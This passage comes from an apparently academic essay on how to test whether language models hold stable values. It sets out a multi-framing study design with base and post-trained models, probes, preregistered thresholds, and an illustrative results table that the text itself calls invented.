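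If the characters view is right, a second profile should also belong to a recognisable character. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role-play in simulated stories, compares a character's decisions with those the same model makes without the character. In one story, a woman who puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint backed away from the forceful act that her description called for. The model also backed away when the character was removed. If supposed characters keep falling back on the same choices, they probably share one profile. The characters view gains support if each makes its own choices under every framing.

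The views are hardest to separate when the Assistant has nearly all the weight. If a framing lowers its weight from 95% to 90%, the yes rate shifts by only 4 points, even on a question where the speakers' yes rates differ by 80 points. With 40 runs per prompt, a yes rate near 50% has a standard error of about 8 points, so the researcher would have to pool many questions to detect the shift.

### Bad prompts or bad questions

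The elicitation and measurement views both predict that averaging over many prompts will help. To tell them apart, researchers can test whether a better instrument also makes individual answers more stable.

To test this, a researcher could write scenarios that cover the same values as the questionnaire but don't assume that the respondent has a family or a body. She would then change the option order, wording and surrounding task in the same ways for both, and compare how individual answers shift.

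A researcher comparing framing effects in old and new scenarios has to measure them in log-odds. A shift of 1 in log-odds moves a yes rate from 50% to 73%, but from 95% only to 98%. If the new scenarios have more obvious answers, their yes rates will look far steadier even though framing affects them just as strongly. Scores from the new scenarios should also be better than the old scores at predicting what a model chooses when it has to give something up, because steadiness alone isn't enough to show stable values. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) likewise argues that using more prompts doesn't settle whether a model answers from an inner "belief".

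### One study for all seven tests

One study could run all of these tests on an open model with a published base version, such as Gemma-3-27B. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) could link a gloomier outlook to post-training only because they also tested the base version. On a questionnaire about how good, safe and alive the world is, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored within the human range, and the post-trained version scored well below that range.

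The researcher writes 60 value questions, each as a questionnaire item and as a scenario for models, and writes a negated version of both. Adding 30 factual and 30 arbitrary questions as controls brings the total to 300 prompts. She puts each prompt into 12 framings: four formats (two option orders, with letters or full sentences as answers), four wordings and four writing tasks. She runs each version 40 times at temperature 1, which gives 144,000 replies. Base models have no chat format, so she asks both the base model and the post-trained one in a plain transcript, then asks the post-trained one again in its chat format. The three sets together contain 432,000 replies.

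*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) proposes a similar design for models that grade answers, and uses 200 simulations to check that the design can recover a phrasing effect of known size. The researcher can go further by training three copies of the base model: one to have a single fixed preference, one on two speakers who disagree, and one on random answers. If her rules misclassify these copies, she shouldn't trust the rules on the original model.

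She runs the remaining tests on smaller sets. She uses the differences among twelve assigned speakers for the characters test and value conflicts for the choices that require a sacrifice. To see how far the effects of training spread, she trains further copies of the model, each on one value. For the internal test, she compares each reading with the reading for a control question in the same format, because *Don't Ask* found that just asking a model to rate something shifts the probe's reading. She also has to rule out a direction that reflects only the meaning of value words. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compared directions for values that a model expresses unprompted with directions for values that a prompt tells it to express. The part common to both reproduced Schwartz's circle, which a model could learn just by understanding the words.

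Finally, she fixes the questions and thresholds before the first run. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) fixed its 18 question pairs in advance and added none after seeing the results. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), simulated respondents almost never chose the lowest category on a scale. Adding relevant details about each person raised that category's share to about 1.3%, still less than a tenth of the human rate, and under the study's registered rule, the researchers could call this only a partial recovery.

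Levy Yeyati and colleagues found correlations of 0.79 to 0.97 between answers to the official and reworded Political Compass statements, so predicting answers to a new paraphrase at 0.8 would be unremarkable. The researcher therefore applies the 0.8 threshold to held-out writing tasks, which are harder to predict. Larger shifts do occur, as in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), where a logically equivalent prompt raised the share of one option from 4.3% to 68.8%. Both results in this table are invented and are for the post-trained model in its chat format.

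| Measure | Threshold | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on value questions, as a share of the shift on arbitrary ones | Below 50% counts against no values | 90% | 35% |
| Correlation of shifts with the assigned speakers' differences | Above 0.5 supports characters | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Prediction error on held-out tasks that a second profile removes | Above 20% supports characters | 41% | 3% |
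| Correlation of a single profile with answers in held-out tasks | Above 0.8 supports elicitation | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Reduction in the framing push with the new instrument | Above 50% supports measurement | 15% | 12% |
| Costly choices that the combined ranking predicts, compared with common opinion | 10 points better supports elicitation | 4 points | 13 points |
| Change in the internal reading between writing tasks, as a share of its change when the meaning is reversed | Below 25% counts as fixed | 70% | 15% |
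| Correlation between the spread of single-value training and the values that speakers share | Above 0.4 supports characters | 0.52 | 0.10 |

Result A supports the characters view. The shifts in the model's answers follow the differences between speakers, and a second profile removes 41% of the error in predicting new tasks. The internal reading also changes with the task, and the effects of training spread to values that the same speakers hold. The first row alone would suggest a model without values, because its value answers shift almost as much as its arbitrary ones. If the base model needed six profiles and the post-trained model only two, post-training would seem to have narrowed the mixture without reducing it to one character.

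Result B supports the elicitation view because the shifts have no common pattern, one profile predicts new tasks well, and the reading stays fixed. The new instrument hardly reduces the framing push, so bad questions don't explain the instability. If it had reduced the push by 70%, the other results would have supported the measurement view. If the base model's value answers shifted as much as its arbitrary ones, and one profile predicted them at only 0.1 with no gain from adding more profiles, the no-values view would be right about the base model, and the preference would have come from post-training.

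### Where the views predict the same answers

Even a perfect version of this study would not settle every disagreement. An advocate of the no-values view can say that the network continues each kind of text, such as a sermon or a forum post, in the way usual for that kind. The answers will then shift together just as they would if the network simulated a bishop and a forum user. If both accounts predict the same probability for every answer under every prompt, no behavioural test can separate them. An internal test may not help either, because a direction that tracks the speaker may also track the kind of text. The two sides would still disagree about whether a regularity in how the network continues sermons counts as a value of the simulated bishop.

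When the Assistant has nearly all the weight, the characters and elicitation views both predict one profile with errors around it. They may still disagree about whose preferences the profile reflects. Beckmann and Butlin understand personas as stable profiles that one can recognise again, and argue that personas matter because they behave more consistently than the network or a single conversation does. But someone who attributes the same preferences to the network will predict the same answers.

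People can also accept all the data in result B and draw opposite conclusions because they require different amounts of consistency. A single profile that correlates at 0.88 with new answers leaves about 23% of their variation unexplained. That is too much for someone who thinks a value must stay the same under every rewording, but not for someone who requires only that it predict new choices better than the alternatives. More runs would make the 23% more precise but wouldn't settle which standard is right. People could also disagree about conduct, such as whether a model values a cause if it gives up other things for it but writes no better essays to support it.
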